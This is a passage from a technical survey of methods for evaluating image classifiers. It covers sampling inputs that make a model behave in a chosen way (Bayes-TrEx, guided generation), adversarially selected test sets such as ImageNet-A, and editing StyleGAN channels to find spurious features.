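Human performance is most useful as evidence that a test is solvable. If people can name the cat made of crosses, the outline contains enough information to identify it, so missing information does not explain a network's failure. A picture that people cannot name may still contain enough information, since the best network clearly beat the best person on three of the six distortions in LAION-C. Human scores also depend on viewing time, instructions and practice, so, like network scores, they are not a fixed ceiling.

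Human judgment is a weaker standard for which features a model ought to use. When the task is to name everyday objects, human usage determines the right name, so a network that calls a furry cushion a cat is wrong. In other tasks, the right answer can be established independently, as when a laboratory test shows whether a patient has a disease. A model that detects the disease from a texture no radiologist notices is not wrong just because it works differently from a radiologist. Its reliability depends on whether the texture also accompanies the disease at other hospitals, which can't be determined by comparing the model with people.

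## Sampling inputs that make a model behave in a chosen way

Sampling inputs that make a model behave in a chosen way can help an evaluator who doesn't yet know which feature to test, because anything the sampled inputs have in common is a candidate for a controlled experiment. By contrast, an evaluator who adds snow to pictures of dogs already suspects that snow matters.

### Sampling at a chosen confidence

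Bayes-TrEx draws ordinary inputs on which a classifier has a chosen confidence $\mathbf p$. By Bayes' rule, their distribution is

$$p(x\mid f(x)=\mathbf p)\propto p(x)\,p(f(x)=\mathbf p\mid x)$$

The classifier gives each input one fixed confidence, so the last factor is zero everywhere outside the level set.

The usual way to sample from such a distribution is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts from some input, proposes a small change, and accepts or rejects the change depending on how probable the new input is. It gets stuck here because almost no images have a confidence of exactly 0.5, so nearly every proposal has probability zero. The probability also doesn't rise as proposals get closer to the target, so nothing guides the sampler toward it.

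Booth and colleagues therefore widen the target. They add imaginary normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the classifier's confidences and ask for inputs whose noisy confidences $u$ equal the target:

$$u_i\mid x\sim\mathcal N(f(x)_i,\sigma^2),\qquad p(x\mid u=\mathbf p)\propto p(x)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert f(x)-\mathbf p\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

An input with a confidence of 0.45 is now less probable than one at 0.5, but still possible. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the distribution approaches the exact one and becomes harder to sample. All the experiments used $\sigma=0.05$.

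A made-up classifier with one feature shows what this does. The feature $x$ follows a standard normal distribution, the classifier's confidence is $f(x)=1/(1+e^{-2(x-1)})$, and the target is 0.5. The confidence reaches 0.5 at $x=1$, where its slope is also 0.5, so near that point $f(x)-0.5\approx0.5(x-1)$. Substituting this gives

$$p(x\mid u=0.5)\propto e^{-x^2/2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{0.25\,(x-1)^2}{2\times0.05^2}\right)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2+100(x-1)^2}{2}\right)$$

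This is a normal distribution with mean $100/101\approx0.99$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{101}\approx0.10$. About 96% of the samples lie within 0.2 of the centre, where the confidence ranges from about 0.40 to 0.59. Only 10% of ordinary data fall in that interval. With $\sigma=0.5$ the relaxation would be nearly useless, because even an input with a confidence of 0 or 1 would have 61% of the weight of one with a confidence of 0.5.

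The slope also affects where the samples come from. Suppose the confidence crossed 0.5 at $x=-1$ as well, but half as steeply. About twice as many samples would come from near $x=-1$ as from near the first crossing, because the band of inputs with nearly the right confidence would be twice as wide.

For images, the sampler searches a generator's latent space, where each point is a short list of coordinates that the generator turns into a picture. The digit and clothing generators in these experiments used five coordinates. For CLEVR, a collection of computer-rendered scenes of simple solids, the coordinates are the list of objects with their shapes, colours and positions.

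### A sphere that was a cylinder

Booth and colleagues find confident errors by leaving a class out of the data distribution. For example, if no scene can contain a sphere, any confident prediction of a sphere is an error, and nobody has to label the scene.

One scene that the sampler found contained only cylinders and cubes, but the classifier was 97.1% confident that it contained one sphere. A saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect the output, highlighted a small red cylinder. Removing this cylinder lowered the confidence to 0.1%. A second scene contained no cubes, but the classifier was 93.5% confident that it contained one. The researchers removed each object in turn, and removing a shiny red cylinder at the front lowered the confidence the most, to 29.0%.

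Removing the cylinder from the rendered scene is a controlled experiment that shows the cylinder caused the error in that scene, but not whether its colour, size, shine or position was responsible. An evaluator could find out by rendering the scene again with the cylinder in blue or with a matte surface.

To search for a chosen behaviour under a chosen shift, the researchers replaced the cubes in the data distribution with cones, which were absent from the classifier's training data. They found scenes in which the classifier confidently counted a cone as a cube.

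A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because either the model never behaves that way or the sampler missed the inputs where it does. Booth and colleagues faced this problem with handwritten digits. Using a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generator whose images tend to be blurry, they found ambiguous images for 38 of the 45 pairs of digits. They had found only 12 such images, covering 10 pairs, among the 10,000 in the ordinary test set. But when they used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which makes sharper images, the search rarely succeeded.

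To find out why, they trained a second classifier to be uncertain between each digit and the next. With the same GAN, the sampler then found ambiguous images for all ten pairs they tried. So the sampler could search the GAN's latent space, but the original classifier was seldom uncertain about sharp digits. Blur probably accounted for much of the ambiguity in the VAE's images.

Other searches failed without such a check. The sampler was supposed to find scenes with no cylinders that the classifier confidently judged to contain two, but the classifier's average confidence on the samples was only 0.545. The researchers had no formal test of whether a chain had run long enough, and they usually stopped after 500 steps because each step with a rendered scene took 3.75 seconds. They warn that finding no bad samples doesn't mean a system has no defects.

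### Guidance functions

Kıral, Aydın and Birbil (2025), in *Guided Data Generation for Understanding Model Behavior*, replace the target confidence with a guidance function $G(x)$, which is low where the model behaves as specified. Minimising $G$ would give a single input, possibly a freakish one. They look instead for a distribution $p$ that balances low values of $G$ against variety:

$$\min_p\;\mathbb E_p[G]-\tau H(p)$$

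Here $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out $p$ is, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how much the spread counts. To solve this, define $p^*(x)=e^{-G(x)/\tau}/Z$, where the constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Then $G=-\tau\ln p^*-\tau\ln Z$, and substituting this gives

$$\mathbb E_p[G]-\tau H(p)=\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,p^*)-\tau\ln Z$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when $p=p^*$ and positive otherwise, so the solution is $p^*\propto e^{-G/\tau}$. At $\tau=0.1$, an input whose $G$ is 0.3 higher than another's is about 20 times less likely.

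$G$ determines what the samples show. In the table, $\ell$ is a loss that is low when its two arguments agree, and the classifiers have two classes, 0 and 1, unless otherwise noted.

| Inputs wanted | Guidance function |
|---|---|
| Classifiers A and B disagree | $\ell(f_A(x),\,1-f_B(x))$ |
| The classifier is undecided | $\lvert f(x)-0.5\rvert^r$, or minus the entropy of the predicted probabilities if there are several classes |
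| A small change in the parameters $\theta^*$ flips the prediction $y_{\theta^*}(x)$ | $\mathbb E_\theta[\ell(f_\theta(x),\,1-y_{\theta^*}(x))]$ |
| The classifier gives label $y'$ | $\ell(f(x),\,y')$ |

The evaluator can add a penalty for straying from a chosen real input.

The second and third rows sound similar but can select different inputs. If a loan applicant's score is 2 points above the cut-off and small changes to the parameters typically move it by 2 points, the decision flips about one time in six. If another applicant's score is 0.5 points above the cut-off and typically moves by 0.1, it is closer to the boundary but the decision almost never flips. When Kıral and colleagues sampled both kinds of input from a neural network trained on credit data, the undecided cases had few recent credit inquiries, while the parameter-sensitive ones covered a wider range.

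Bayes-TrEx is a special case, with $\tau=1$ and

$$G(x)=\frac{\lVert f(x)-\mathbf p\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}-\ln p(x)$$

The last term keeps the samples plausible, and guided generation omits it unless the evaluator supplies something similar. In one demonstration, Kıral and colleagues trained two classifiers on points arranged in two concentric rings and sampled inputs on which they disagreed. The samples clustered near the centre, where there were no training points, which is useful to know if such inputs occur in practice.

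In linear regression, the missing term can arise without being added explicitly. Suppose a regression predicts $\hat y(x)=\hat\theta^\top x+\hat b$, and the evaluator wants inputs with a prediction near $w$. With fixed parameters, $G=\frac12(\hat y(x)-w)^2$ doesn't give a proper distribution if there are two or more features, because the features can grow without bound in combinations that leave the prediction unchanged. Kıral and colleagues avoid this by averaging over parameters drawn with probability proportional to $e^{-F/\tau}$, where $F$ is half the mean squared error on the training data.

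This parameter distribution is normal and centred on the least-squares solution. Its covariance is $\tau(D^\top D/N)^{-1}$, where $D$ is the table of $N$ training inputs with a column of ones for the intercept. (The theorem in the paper prints the inverse of this matrix, but the proof has it right.) If the training inputs have mean $\bar x$ and covariance $A$, the variance of the prediction at $x$ works out as $\tau[1+(x-\bar x)^\top A^{-1}(x-\bar x)]$. The average squared error is the squared error of the average prediction plus this variance, so

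$$G(x)=\tfrac12(\hat y(x)-w)^2+\tfrac\tau2(x-\bar x)^\top A^{-1}(x-\bar x)+\text{const}$$

and, using the same temperature for the inputs,

$$p^*(x)\propto\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12(x-\bar x)^\top A^{-1}(x-\bar x)\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\hat y(x)-w)^2}{2\tau}\right)$$

The first factor is a normal distribution fitted to the training inputs. Averaging over the parameters has put a data distribution back, and the result has the same form as the relaxed posterior of Bayes-TrEx, with $\sigma^2=\tau$. The samples centre on

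$$\bar x+\frac{A\hat\theta}{\tau+\hat\theta^\top A\hat\theta}\,(w-\hat y(\bar x))$$

This formula shows that a feature can stand out in the samples even if the model doesn't use it. Suppose a model predicts spending from income and ignores age, but income and age have a correlation of 0.6. Both are measured in standard deviations from the mean, and the model has a coefficient of 1 on income and an intercept of zero. With a target of 2 and $\tau=0.25$, the samples centre on an income of 1.6 and an age of 0.96, so they are older than average only because age correlates with income. To check whether the model uses age, the evaluator has to change age while holding income fixed.

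### Langevin steps

To draw samples from $p^*$, Kıral and colleagues use the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. From the current input $x$ it proposes

$$\tilde x=x-\eta\nabla G(x)+\sqrt{2\eta\tau}\;\varepsilon$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. The gradient term moves the input towards lower $G$, and the noise keeps the chain from settling in one place. Steps of finite size would slightly distort the distribution, so the algorithm accepts the proposal only with probability

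$$\alpha=\min\!\left\{1,\;\frac{e^{-G(\tilde x)/\tau}\,q(x\mid\tilde x)}{e^{-G(x)/\tau}\,q(\tilde x\mid x)}\right\},\qquad q(x'\mid x)\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x'-x+\eta\nabla G(x)\rVert^2}{4\eta\tau}\right)$$

and otherwise stays at $x$ for another turn. The $q$ terms correct for steps that are easier to make in one direction than in the other. If they are equal, a step that raises $G$ by 0.1 at $\tau=0.1$ has a 37% chance of acceptance. The unknown constant $Z$ cancels out of the ratio, so the algorithm never has to calculate it.

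The method has to be modified for decision trees, because their output is flat between jumps and so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Kıral and colleagues estimate a slope by evaluating $G$ on many noisy copies of the input, but keep the unsmoothed $G$ in the acceptance test. Their code assumes that this slope is the same at both ends of a step, so for trees the samples follow $p^*$ only approximately.

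One experiment used a dataset of chemical measurements of wines from three regions. A random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) had an accuracy of 94.4% on real wines, and a single tree had 88.8%. The sampler found 50 invented wines that the tree assigned to one region with certainty, while the forest gave the three regions average probabilities of 31%, 40% and 29%. The tree classified these wines by colour intensity alone. They had the pale colour of the region it chose, but their average level of proline, an amino acid, was more than twice the usual level for that region and closer to the level in another.

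For images, the algorithm moves through a latent space, as Bayes-TrEx does. It uses $G(\varphi(z))$ in place of $G(x)$, where $\varphi$ maps the latent coordinates $z$ to an image.

### Where two credit models disagree

Kıral and colleagues also trained two models to classify home-equity credit applicants as good or bad risks. One was a logistic regression with an accuracy of 70.5%, and the other was XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, with 71.8%. The models disagreed on 5.5% of the test cases and on 90.1% of the samples generated with the disagreement function.

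The 90.1% confirms that the sampler did its job. It isn't an estimate of anything about applicants. The more informative result is where the samples lie. In the cases where XGBoost predicted a bad risk and the logistic regression a good one, three features differed visibly from the test data:

- The total number of credit accounts was lower.
- The number of months since the applicant last opened an account was often much larger.
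- The number of accounts opened in the past 12 months was higher.

The last two don't fit together well, because someone who last opened an account 20 months ago can't have opened any in the past 12. The published distributions cover each feature separately, so they don't show how many of the generated applicants are impossible, but the method doesn't exclude such applicants. Kıral and colleagues list constraints between features as future work.

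The choice of coordinates may also have contributed. The sampler worked with unbounded numbers and mapped them into each feature's range with a sigmoid function. Large stretches of those numbers correspond to values near the ends of the range, so without a penalty to counteract this, extreme values appear often regardless of the two models' outputs. A long tail in the samples is therefore weak evidence that the models disagree there. The obvious next step is to check whether the models disagree more often than usual about real applicants with few accounts.

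Real applicants also have known outcomes to check predictions against, which synthetic applicants lack. Whenever two models disagree about a yes-or-no outcome, exactly one of them is right. XGBoost is 1.3 points more accurate and the models disagree on 5.5% of cases, so XGBoost alone must have been right on about 3.4% of all cases and the logistic regression alone on about 2.1%.

### From orange samples to real goldfish

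The goldfish study in the same paper starts with generated samples and ends with a test on real data. Kıral and colleagues searched the latent space of a small pre-trained autoencoder to generate images that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified as goldfish. Searching at full size gave images whose parts didn't match, so they started with tiny images and used each result as the starting point for a larger one, up to 256 by 256 pixels.

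Most of the images generated for "goldfish" barely resembled fish but contained patches of orange, often with a small dark spot like an eye. Images generated for "snail" had curved lines like antennae. The researchers concluded that colour might be an important cue for goldfish, and tested this by turning the 50 real photographs of each class in ImageNet's validation set grey or swapping two of their three colour channels. The table gives the number classified correctly out of 50.

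| | Goldfish | Snail | Broccoli | Cucumber | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48 | 45 | 46 | 36 | 48 |
| Greyscale | 34 | 44 | 44 | 28 | 48 |
| Red and green swapped | 40 | 40 | 40 | 25 | 49 |
| Red and blue swapped | 31 | 42 | 42 | 36 | 48 |
| Green and blue swapped | 46 | 41 | 37 | 31 | 49 |

Removing the colour reduced the number of goldfish the classifier recognised from 48 to 34, and the number of snails from 45 to 44. A loss of 14 in 50 goldfish is too large to be chance, even in a sample this small. Colour therefore helps the classifier recognise goldfish, but it can recognise most of them without it.

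Orange contains a lot of red, some green and little blue. Swapping the green and blue channels turns it into a pinkish red, and the model classified two fewer goldfish correctly, which could easily be chance. Swapping red and blue turns it into a shade of blue, and the model classified 17 fewer correctly. The green vegetables show a similar pattern, although nobody had generated samples for them. Swapping red and blue, which leaves the green channel unchanged, reduced accuracy on them the least.

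These edits recolour the whole photograph, including the water, so they don't prove that the orange of the fish itself matters. Recolouring only the fish would test that. Kıral and colleagues infer from the zebra result that the model relies on the colours black and white, but a model that relied on the animal's stripes or outline would have done equally well on these photographs. No one tested the dark spot or the antennae.

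The generated images alone could not have supported the colour hypothesis, because an image optimised to produce "goldfish" may exaggerate whatever raises that output most easily. But they suggested a test that used existing labels and took 250 classifications per class.

### Real photographs chosen for failure

An evaluator can search a large collection of real inputs instead of inventing new ones. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A this way. They downloaded pictures of 200 ImageNet classes from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist and ran two versions of a ResNet-50 on them. They discarded a picture if either version classified any of ten crops of it correctly or gave the right class more than 15% confidence. They then limited each confusion, such as a Persian cat classified as a lynx, to 15 pictures, and chose clear pictures of a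 single object by hand.

For dragonflies, the selection went as follows:

| Stage | Pictures |
|---|---|
| Downloaded | 81,413 |
| Left after the ResNet-50 filter | 8,925 |
| Left after limiting repeated confusions | 1,452 |
| Chosen by hand | 80 |

The finished set has 7,500 pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that the graduate students who helped build it can classify about 90% of them. Ordinary classifiers correctly label at least 90% of the usual ImageNet pictures of these classes. On ImageNet-A, a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2%, and the best network in the paper, a vision transformer, scored 28.2%. These scores are now dated, but they show that the errors were not specific to the networks used as the filter.

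After looking through tens of thousands of candidates, the researchers also reported that the classifiers seemed to be misled by associating wood with nails, snow with shovels, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. Like the orange goldfish explanation, these are hypotheses, because the filter had removed the pictures that the classifiers got right, and many of those may also have had snow in them.

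Unlike sampling, this method guarantees that the input is a real photograph, but it can only find what is already in the collection. ImageNet's own test set was too small, and the first filter would have left some classes with no pictures.

### Images made to split models

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, wanted to know which of several networks best predicts human judgements. Networks with high accuracy mostly agree on ordinary test images, so such images can't separate them well. The researchers therefore made images on which two networks disagree as sharply as possible. For networks A and B and classes $a$ and $b$, they define the controversiality of an image as

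$$c(x)=\min\{\,p_A(a\mid x),\;1-p_A(b\mid x),\;p_B(b\mid x),\;1-p_B(a\mid x)\,\}$$

The score is high only if A detects $a$ but not $b$, and B detects $b$ but not $a$. A program starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise this score. The researchers keep images that reach 0.75.

The search doesn't require the correct label, because two networks that give incompatible answers can't both be right. A person has to judge only the finished image. An adversarial perturbation, by contrast, relies on the assumption that the change is too small to alter the label.

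In the first experiment, 30 people rated how likely it was that each digit was present in 720 of these images, 20 for each of the 36 pairs of the nine networks, and in 100 ordinary handwritten digits. The network that best predicted the ratings models what images of each digit look like, not only how to tell the digits apart. When the images were made for a pair of conventional classifiers, people usually saw no digit at all, which counted against both classifiers.

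On the ordinary digits alone, however, the conventional classifiers predicted the ratings better than the overall winner did. Similarly, in a second experiment with small photographs, a hybrid network was best overall, but a conventional one was best on the ordinary photographs. The overall ranking therefore depends on the mix of images, and in the first experiment 88% of them were designed to make the models disagree. Golan and colleagues defend this mix as a severe test of how a network generalises, but it would be an odd way to estimate performance on people's actual handwriting.

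### Can such sets rank models?

Suppose three invented models are each right on 90% of ordinary images, and their errors are independent of one another. They are equally good, but their scores depend on whose errors the evaluator used to build the test:

| Test set | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Images that A gets wrong | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Images that A or B gets wrong | 47% | 47% | 90% |

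Using both A and B as sources makes the set fair between those two, but C still appears far better. Real models share some errors, so C's advantage would be smaller in practice, though it wouldn't usually disappear.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured the problem on four English-language tests, using each of 18 language models in turn as the source. The filter trains many simple classifiers on the source model's internal features, removes the test questions that enough of these classifiers get right, and repeats. Filtering with stronger sources generally lowered all models' scores, but the models' ranking changed with the source. Scores dropped further for models fine-tuned from the same base as the source.

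The instability could come from the bias in the invented example, or from noise, because a strong filter leaves questions on which every model is close to guessing. On MNLI, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest source, all of them scored between about 35% and 45%, and guessing would score 33%. If 500 questions remained, the difference between two such scores would have a standard error of about 3 points, so 18 models in a 10-point range couldn't be ranked reliably. On the two tests of commonsense reasoning, scores stayed well above chance and stronger models still tended to rank higher.

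The filter also favoured questions on which the human annotators had disagreed, so a model that "fails" one may have given the same answer as a large minority of people. Selecting examples that models fail on also collects mislabelled ones, which Booth and colleagues found among the confident errors in ordinary test sets. The hand-picking for ImageNet-A and the ratings that Golan and colleagues collected produce labels that don't depend on the models, but they are the slow part of the work.

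Freezing the set makes models easier to compare, because they are all tested on the same samples. Booth and colleagues compared two digit classifiers, one of which had also trained on unlabelled images from the test domain. That classifier was more accurate on ordinary test images, 71% against 61%, but less accurate on samples where each model was highly confident, 72% against 80%. Booth and colleagues took the lower accuracy as a sign of overconfidence. However, each model had its own 100 samples, so the 8-point gap has a standard error of about 6 points and could be due to chance.

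A frozen set tests all models on the same questions. But it is still biased against the source model and related models, and developers can train on it once it is public.

Using several source models spreads the bias among them. Golan and colleagues spread it evenly by making the same number of images for every pair of candidate models, so no candidate is targeted more often than another. This works for a fixed set of models, but a model added later has had no images made to expose its errors. Adding it fairly would require new images for its pairing with every existing candidate, and new human judgements.

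Reweighting can recover ordinary accuracy if the evaluator has kept a record of the selection. Say that a source model fails on 1,000 of 10,000 ordinary labelled images. The evaluator tests another model on 500 of those failures and on 500 of the other 9,000 images, and it gets 60% and 98% right. Its estimated accuracy on ordinary images is

$$0.1\times0.60+0.9\times0.98=94.2\%$$

with a standard error of about 0.6 points, slightly better than 1,000 random images would give. The hard images get extra attention without distorting the total. This isn't possible with ImageNet-A, because it contains no images that the source model got right.

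The same difficulty is more extreme for generated samples. In the one-feature example at the start of this section, undoing the selection would require weighting a sample at $x=0$, the most common kind of ordinary input, about four trillion times as heavily as one at $x=1$, but the sampler will practically never produce a sample at $x=0$. The constant that cancels out of the acceptance test would show how common the behaviour is in ordinary data. An evaluator who wants a failure rate therefore has to estimate this constant separately or count failures on ordinary inputs.

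## Changing one named feature until the output changes

Samples that share a behaviour usually differ from ordinary data in several ways, so an evaluator needs a further experiment to find out which difference matters. This is easy with a suitable image generator: the evaluator generates one picture, moves it along a single direction of the latent space and watches the tested model's output. CNS-Bench varies snow in a similar way, but its builders chose snow in advance, whereas the programs in this section use the tested model's output to find the directions.

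### Style channels

The method needs directions that each change one feature. StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network, has unusually good ones. It turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a second list $w$, then $w$ into a much longer list of style parameters $s$. Each style parameter, or channel, adjusts one internal component of the network during image generation.

In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) counted 9,088 channels in a StyleGAN that generates faces. Of these, 3,040 affect the whole picture, and 1,871 of the rest act mainly on one region, most often clothes or hair. Different channels control whether an ear is visible, what shape it is and whether it has an earring.

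An evaluator who already has a feature in mind, such as grey hair, can find its channel from 10 to 30 example faces. For each example, the evaluator calculates how many standard deviations each channel lies from its average over all generated faces. If these deviations have mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ over the examples, the channel's relevance is

$$\theta_c=\frac{|\mu_c|}{\sigma_c}$$

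A channel that is two standard deviations above average in every grey-haired face therefore ranks above one that is very high in a few and normal in the others.

### How Detect tests a glasses classifier

Chen and colleagues built a program called Detect that needs no feature in advance. For a classifier that decides whether a face wears glasses, it works as follows:

1. Generate a random face and record the classifier's logit for glasses, which is positive if the answer is "glasses" and negative if not.
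2. Estimate the effect of every channel on the logit. If the classifier's internals are accessible, the gradient $\partial F_t(G(s))/\partial s$ gives all the effects in one backward pass. If not, Detect changes each channel slightly and measures the difference, which takes 9,088 runs of the classifier.
3. Keep the 15 channels with the largest effects in each coarse or middle layer of the generator, and the top five in each fine layer. Coarse layers control properties like shape and pose, and fine layers mostly affect texture and light.
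4. Move each of these channels, one at a time, by a fixed step in the direction that lowers the classifier's confidence. With $\alpha_c$ for the channel's estimated effect, the step is

$$\delta_c=-10\;\mathrm{sign}(\alpha_c)\,\mathrm{sign}(F_t)$$

5. If the confidence falls by more than 40% of the original logit, show a vision-language model the face before and after the change, with a map of the differences. Ask it whether glasses have appeared or disappeared, and take a majority vote over several faces for each channel.
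6. If the glasses have not changed, mark the channel as spurious and keep the face's original label. If they have, adjust the step until the face lies close to the classifier's decision boundary, and have the vision-language model label the result.

The 40% threshold is relative to the starting logit. For a face with a logit of 5, the logit must drop by more than 2 for a channel to count as spurious, but for a face with a logit of 0.5, a drop of just over 0.2 is enough. The number of spurious channels therefore depends partly on how many faces started close to the boundary.

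Chen and colleagues compared ways of ranking the channels on 50 faces. Moving the channels chosen by gradient lowered the logit by 0.51 on average, or by 0.58 when they averaged the gradient over ten noisy copies of each face. Finite differences lowered it by only 0.06 and took 140 seconds per face instead of about 6. A finite difference with a small enough step should nearly equal the gradient, so the step size may have been the problem. For now, the method looks much weaker for models whose internals the evaluator can't access.

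### What Detect found

The experiments covered glasses and gender in CelebA, a collection of face photographs with 40 labelled attributes, as well as dog breeds and cars. Chen and colleagues compared Detect with Mimicry, an earlier program that blends the $w$ lists of two generated images from different classes until the result lies near the decision boundary. Blending changes many features at once. To make the comparison fair, they used a simplified version of Detect that skips the vision-language model's relevance judgement and tries all the sensitive channels.

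| Task | Similarity to starting image, Detect | Similarity, Mimicry | Distance from boundary, Detect | Distance, Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 3.00 |
| Gender | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 1.87 |
| Cars | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Dog breeds | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

Detect preserved more of the original picture than Mimicry on every task, but got closer to the boundary only on faces. Restricting Detect to channels that visibly change gender raised its distance from the boundary on that task from 0.57 to 2.44, which is farther than Mimicry's. Chen and colleagues suggest that changing gender requires changes all over the face, which one channel can't make.

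Detect was also faster, taking 1 to 4 seconds per test, compared with 12 to 97 for Mimicry. Its time of 1.3 seconds for glasses presumably excludes ranking the channels, which took 6 seconds in the previous experiment. With those 6 seconds added, Detect would still be much faster on glasses, but not much faster on dog breeds, where Mimicry took 12 seconds.

The main experiment compared two classifiers that detect glasses on 88 random faces. One was a ResNet-50, a convolutional network with all its layers trained on CelebA. The other was SWAG, a vision transformer whose pre-trained layers stayed fixed while a small new output network learned the attributes. On real photographs, the ResNet-50 was 99.7% accurate and SWAG was 99.2% accurate.

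| | ResNet-50 | SWAG |
|---|---|---|
| Edited faces with a large drop in confidence | 548 | 524 |
| Those whose channel mattered on more than one face | 415 | 168 |
| Of these, glasses changed | 329 (79%) | 55 (33%) |
| Of these, glasses did not change | 86 (21%) | 113 (67%) |

Among the recurring channels, SWAG's large drops came mostly from changes unrelated to glasses. Its leading spurious features were broad, such as face width, lighting and exposure. The ResNet's were more local and included eyebrow height, clothing and the style of the frame.

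Chen and colleagues also report the share of influential channels that are relevant, which is 0.65 for the ResNet and 0.41 for SWAG. These figures are harder to interpret because some channels apparently count as both relevant and spurious. The ResNet has 68 relevant and 36 spurious channels, a total of 104, but only 94 channels met the selection rule. For SWAG the total is 95, but only 60 channels met the rule. The channels counted twice may be ones that change the glasses on some faces and not on others.

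The paper's abstract presents the contrast as one between convolutional models and transformers. The experiment can't support that, because it tested only one model of each kind and the two also differ in training. Chen and colleagues suggest that SWAG's fixed layers kept it from adapting to the task. Testing a ResNet with fixed layers and a fully trained transformer would help separate the explanations. There is also less evidence on SWAG, because two thirds of its large drops involved channels that mattered on only one face and so weren't counted.

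Frame style is a doubtful example of a shortcut. A thin frame fits the definition of a spurious feature because it doesn't change the correct label, but it does make the glasses harder to see. Lower confidence on thin frames is therefore much less worrying than lower confidence on faces with high eyebrows.

The same problem affects the test of YOLOv8, a car detector, where the spurious features included colour saturation, contrast and a bronze tint. The generator draws only cars, so Chen and colleagues treated every change as irrelevant, and even a change that nearly hid the car in shadow would count as a spurious feature.

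The second baseline was SpRAy, which makes heatmaps of the pixels that influence a classifier and groups similar maps. The maps mostly highlighted the area around the glasses and formed no clear groups. A heatmap of that area can't separate the effect of the frame from that of the eyebrows just above it, but editing the image can. Nobody had planted a known shortcut in the classifiers, so the comparison can't show how many real shortcuts either method missed.

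Chen and colleagues retrained the ResNet's last layer on a mixture of 80% real and 20% generated faces. Its accuracy on real photographs stayed at 99.7%, while its accuracy on generated faces held back from the retraining rose from 93.5% to 100%. The classifier therefore already agreed with the assigned label on most of these faces before retraining, and a changed answer is correct when an edit really removes the glasses. The held-back faces came from the same generator and labelling model as the generated training faces, so the improvement may not extend to unusual real faces.

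### Does a channel change only one thing?

Chen and colleagues chose StyleGAN's channels because they have a disentanglement score of 0.75, compared with 0.54 for the numbers in $w$. Both scores come from Wu and colleagues, who generated 500,000 faces and ran 40 attribute classifiers on them. They kept the 31 attributes that were neither very rare nor nearly universal, and trained regression models to predict each attribute from the channels.

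Disentanglement is high when each channel helps to predict only one attribute. In the usual definition, $P_{ck}$ is the share of channel $c$'s predictive importance that goes to attribute $k$. With $K$ attributes, the channel's score is

$$D_c=1+\sum_{k=1}^{K}P_{ck}\log_K P_{ck}$$

and the overall score is an average that gives more weight to more important channels. A channel that matters for only one attribute scores 1, and one that matters equally for all of them scores 0. But with 31 attributes, a channel that matters equally for two still scores 0.80, and one that matters equally for three scores 0.68. An overall score of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of the channels are clean. It would be possible even if every channel affected two or three attributes.

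The score can be too low or too high. Lipstick and heavy make-up tend to occur together, so a channel that changes only lipstick may also help to predict make-up, which lowers its score unfairly. Side effects outside the 31 attributes don't lower the score, so it can also miss real changes. The score also depends on the images. In a second experiment, which used slightly less natural faces, the channels scored 0.63.

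*Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) found that the direction in StyleGAN's $w$ that makes a face older also adds glasses. The usual remedy is to subtract the glasses direction from the age direction, but this hardly helps because the two are already almost perpendicular, which leaves little to subtract. *InterFaceGAN* (2020) also found age and glasses entangled in both $z$ and $w$. These results concern directions rather than single channels, but they show that two directions can look independent in the latent space and still change the same thing in the picture.

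Detect ignores the small side effects of adding or removing glasses, so it doesn't attribute the change in output to the eyebrows when the glasses have visibly changed. But a channel might raise the eyebrows and also make the frame a little fainter. The vision-language model would correctly answer that glasses are still present, and Detect would mark the channel as spurious, even if the fainter frame caused the whole drop in the classifier's confidence. An evaluator could check for this by pasting the original glasses onto the edited face and running the classifier again.

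The vision-language model can also be wrong. To choose one, Chen and colleagues compared several models' answers with those of 69 people on 1,069 questions. Agreement was generally high, but judging whether an edit had changed the glasses was harder than labelling a finished picture. Majority voting helps if the mistakes are independent, in which case a model that is right 80% of the time is right about 90% of the time after three votes. It won't correct a consistent error, such as regularly missing thin frames. The question also covers only glasses, so identifying the other change as "eyebrow height" is a separate judgement that could also be wrong.

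### Coarse and fine features

Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, tested whole levels of detail instead of single channels. They perturbed the internal activations of BigGAN, an ImageNet image generator, at 18 points. Early perturbations change large features, such as the shape of a building, and late ones change details, such as the texture of a brick. They scaled each perturbation by the neuron's usual variation, so that a perturbation of a given size was about equally unusual for every neuron. Detect, by contrast, moves every channel by the same 10 units.

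For each generated picture they picked a wrong class at random, for example "goldfish" for a volcano, and used gradients to find a perturbation that made the classifier choose that class. They limited the perturbation's total size and gradually raised the limit until the search succeeded. The table gives the average size needed, so higher numbers mean a more robust classifier.

| Classifier | First six points | Middle six | Last six | All 18 |
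|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| EfficientNet | 97 | 22 | 24 | 36 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained (Engstrom) | 33 | 21 | 141 | 36 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained ("Fast") | 29 | 22 | 102 | 35 |

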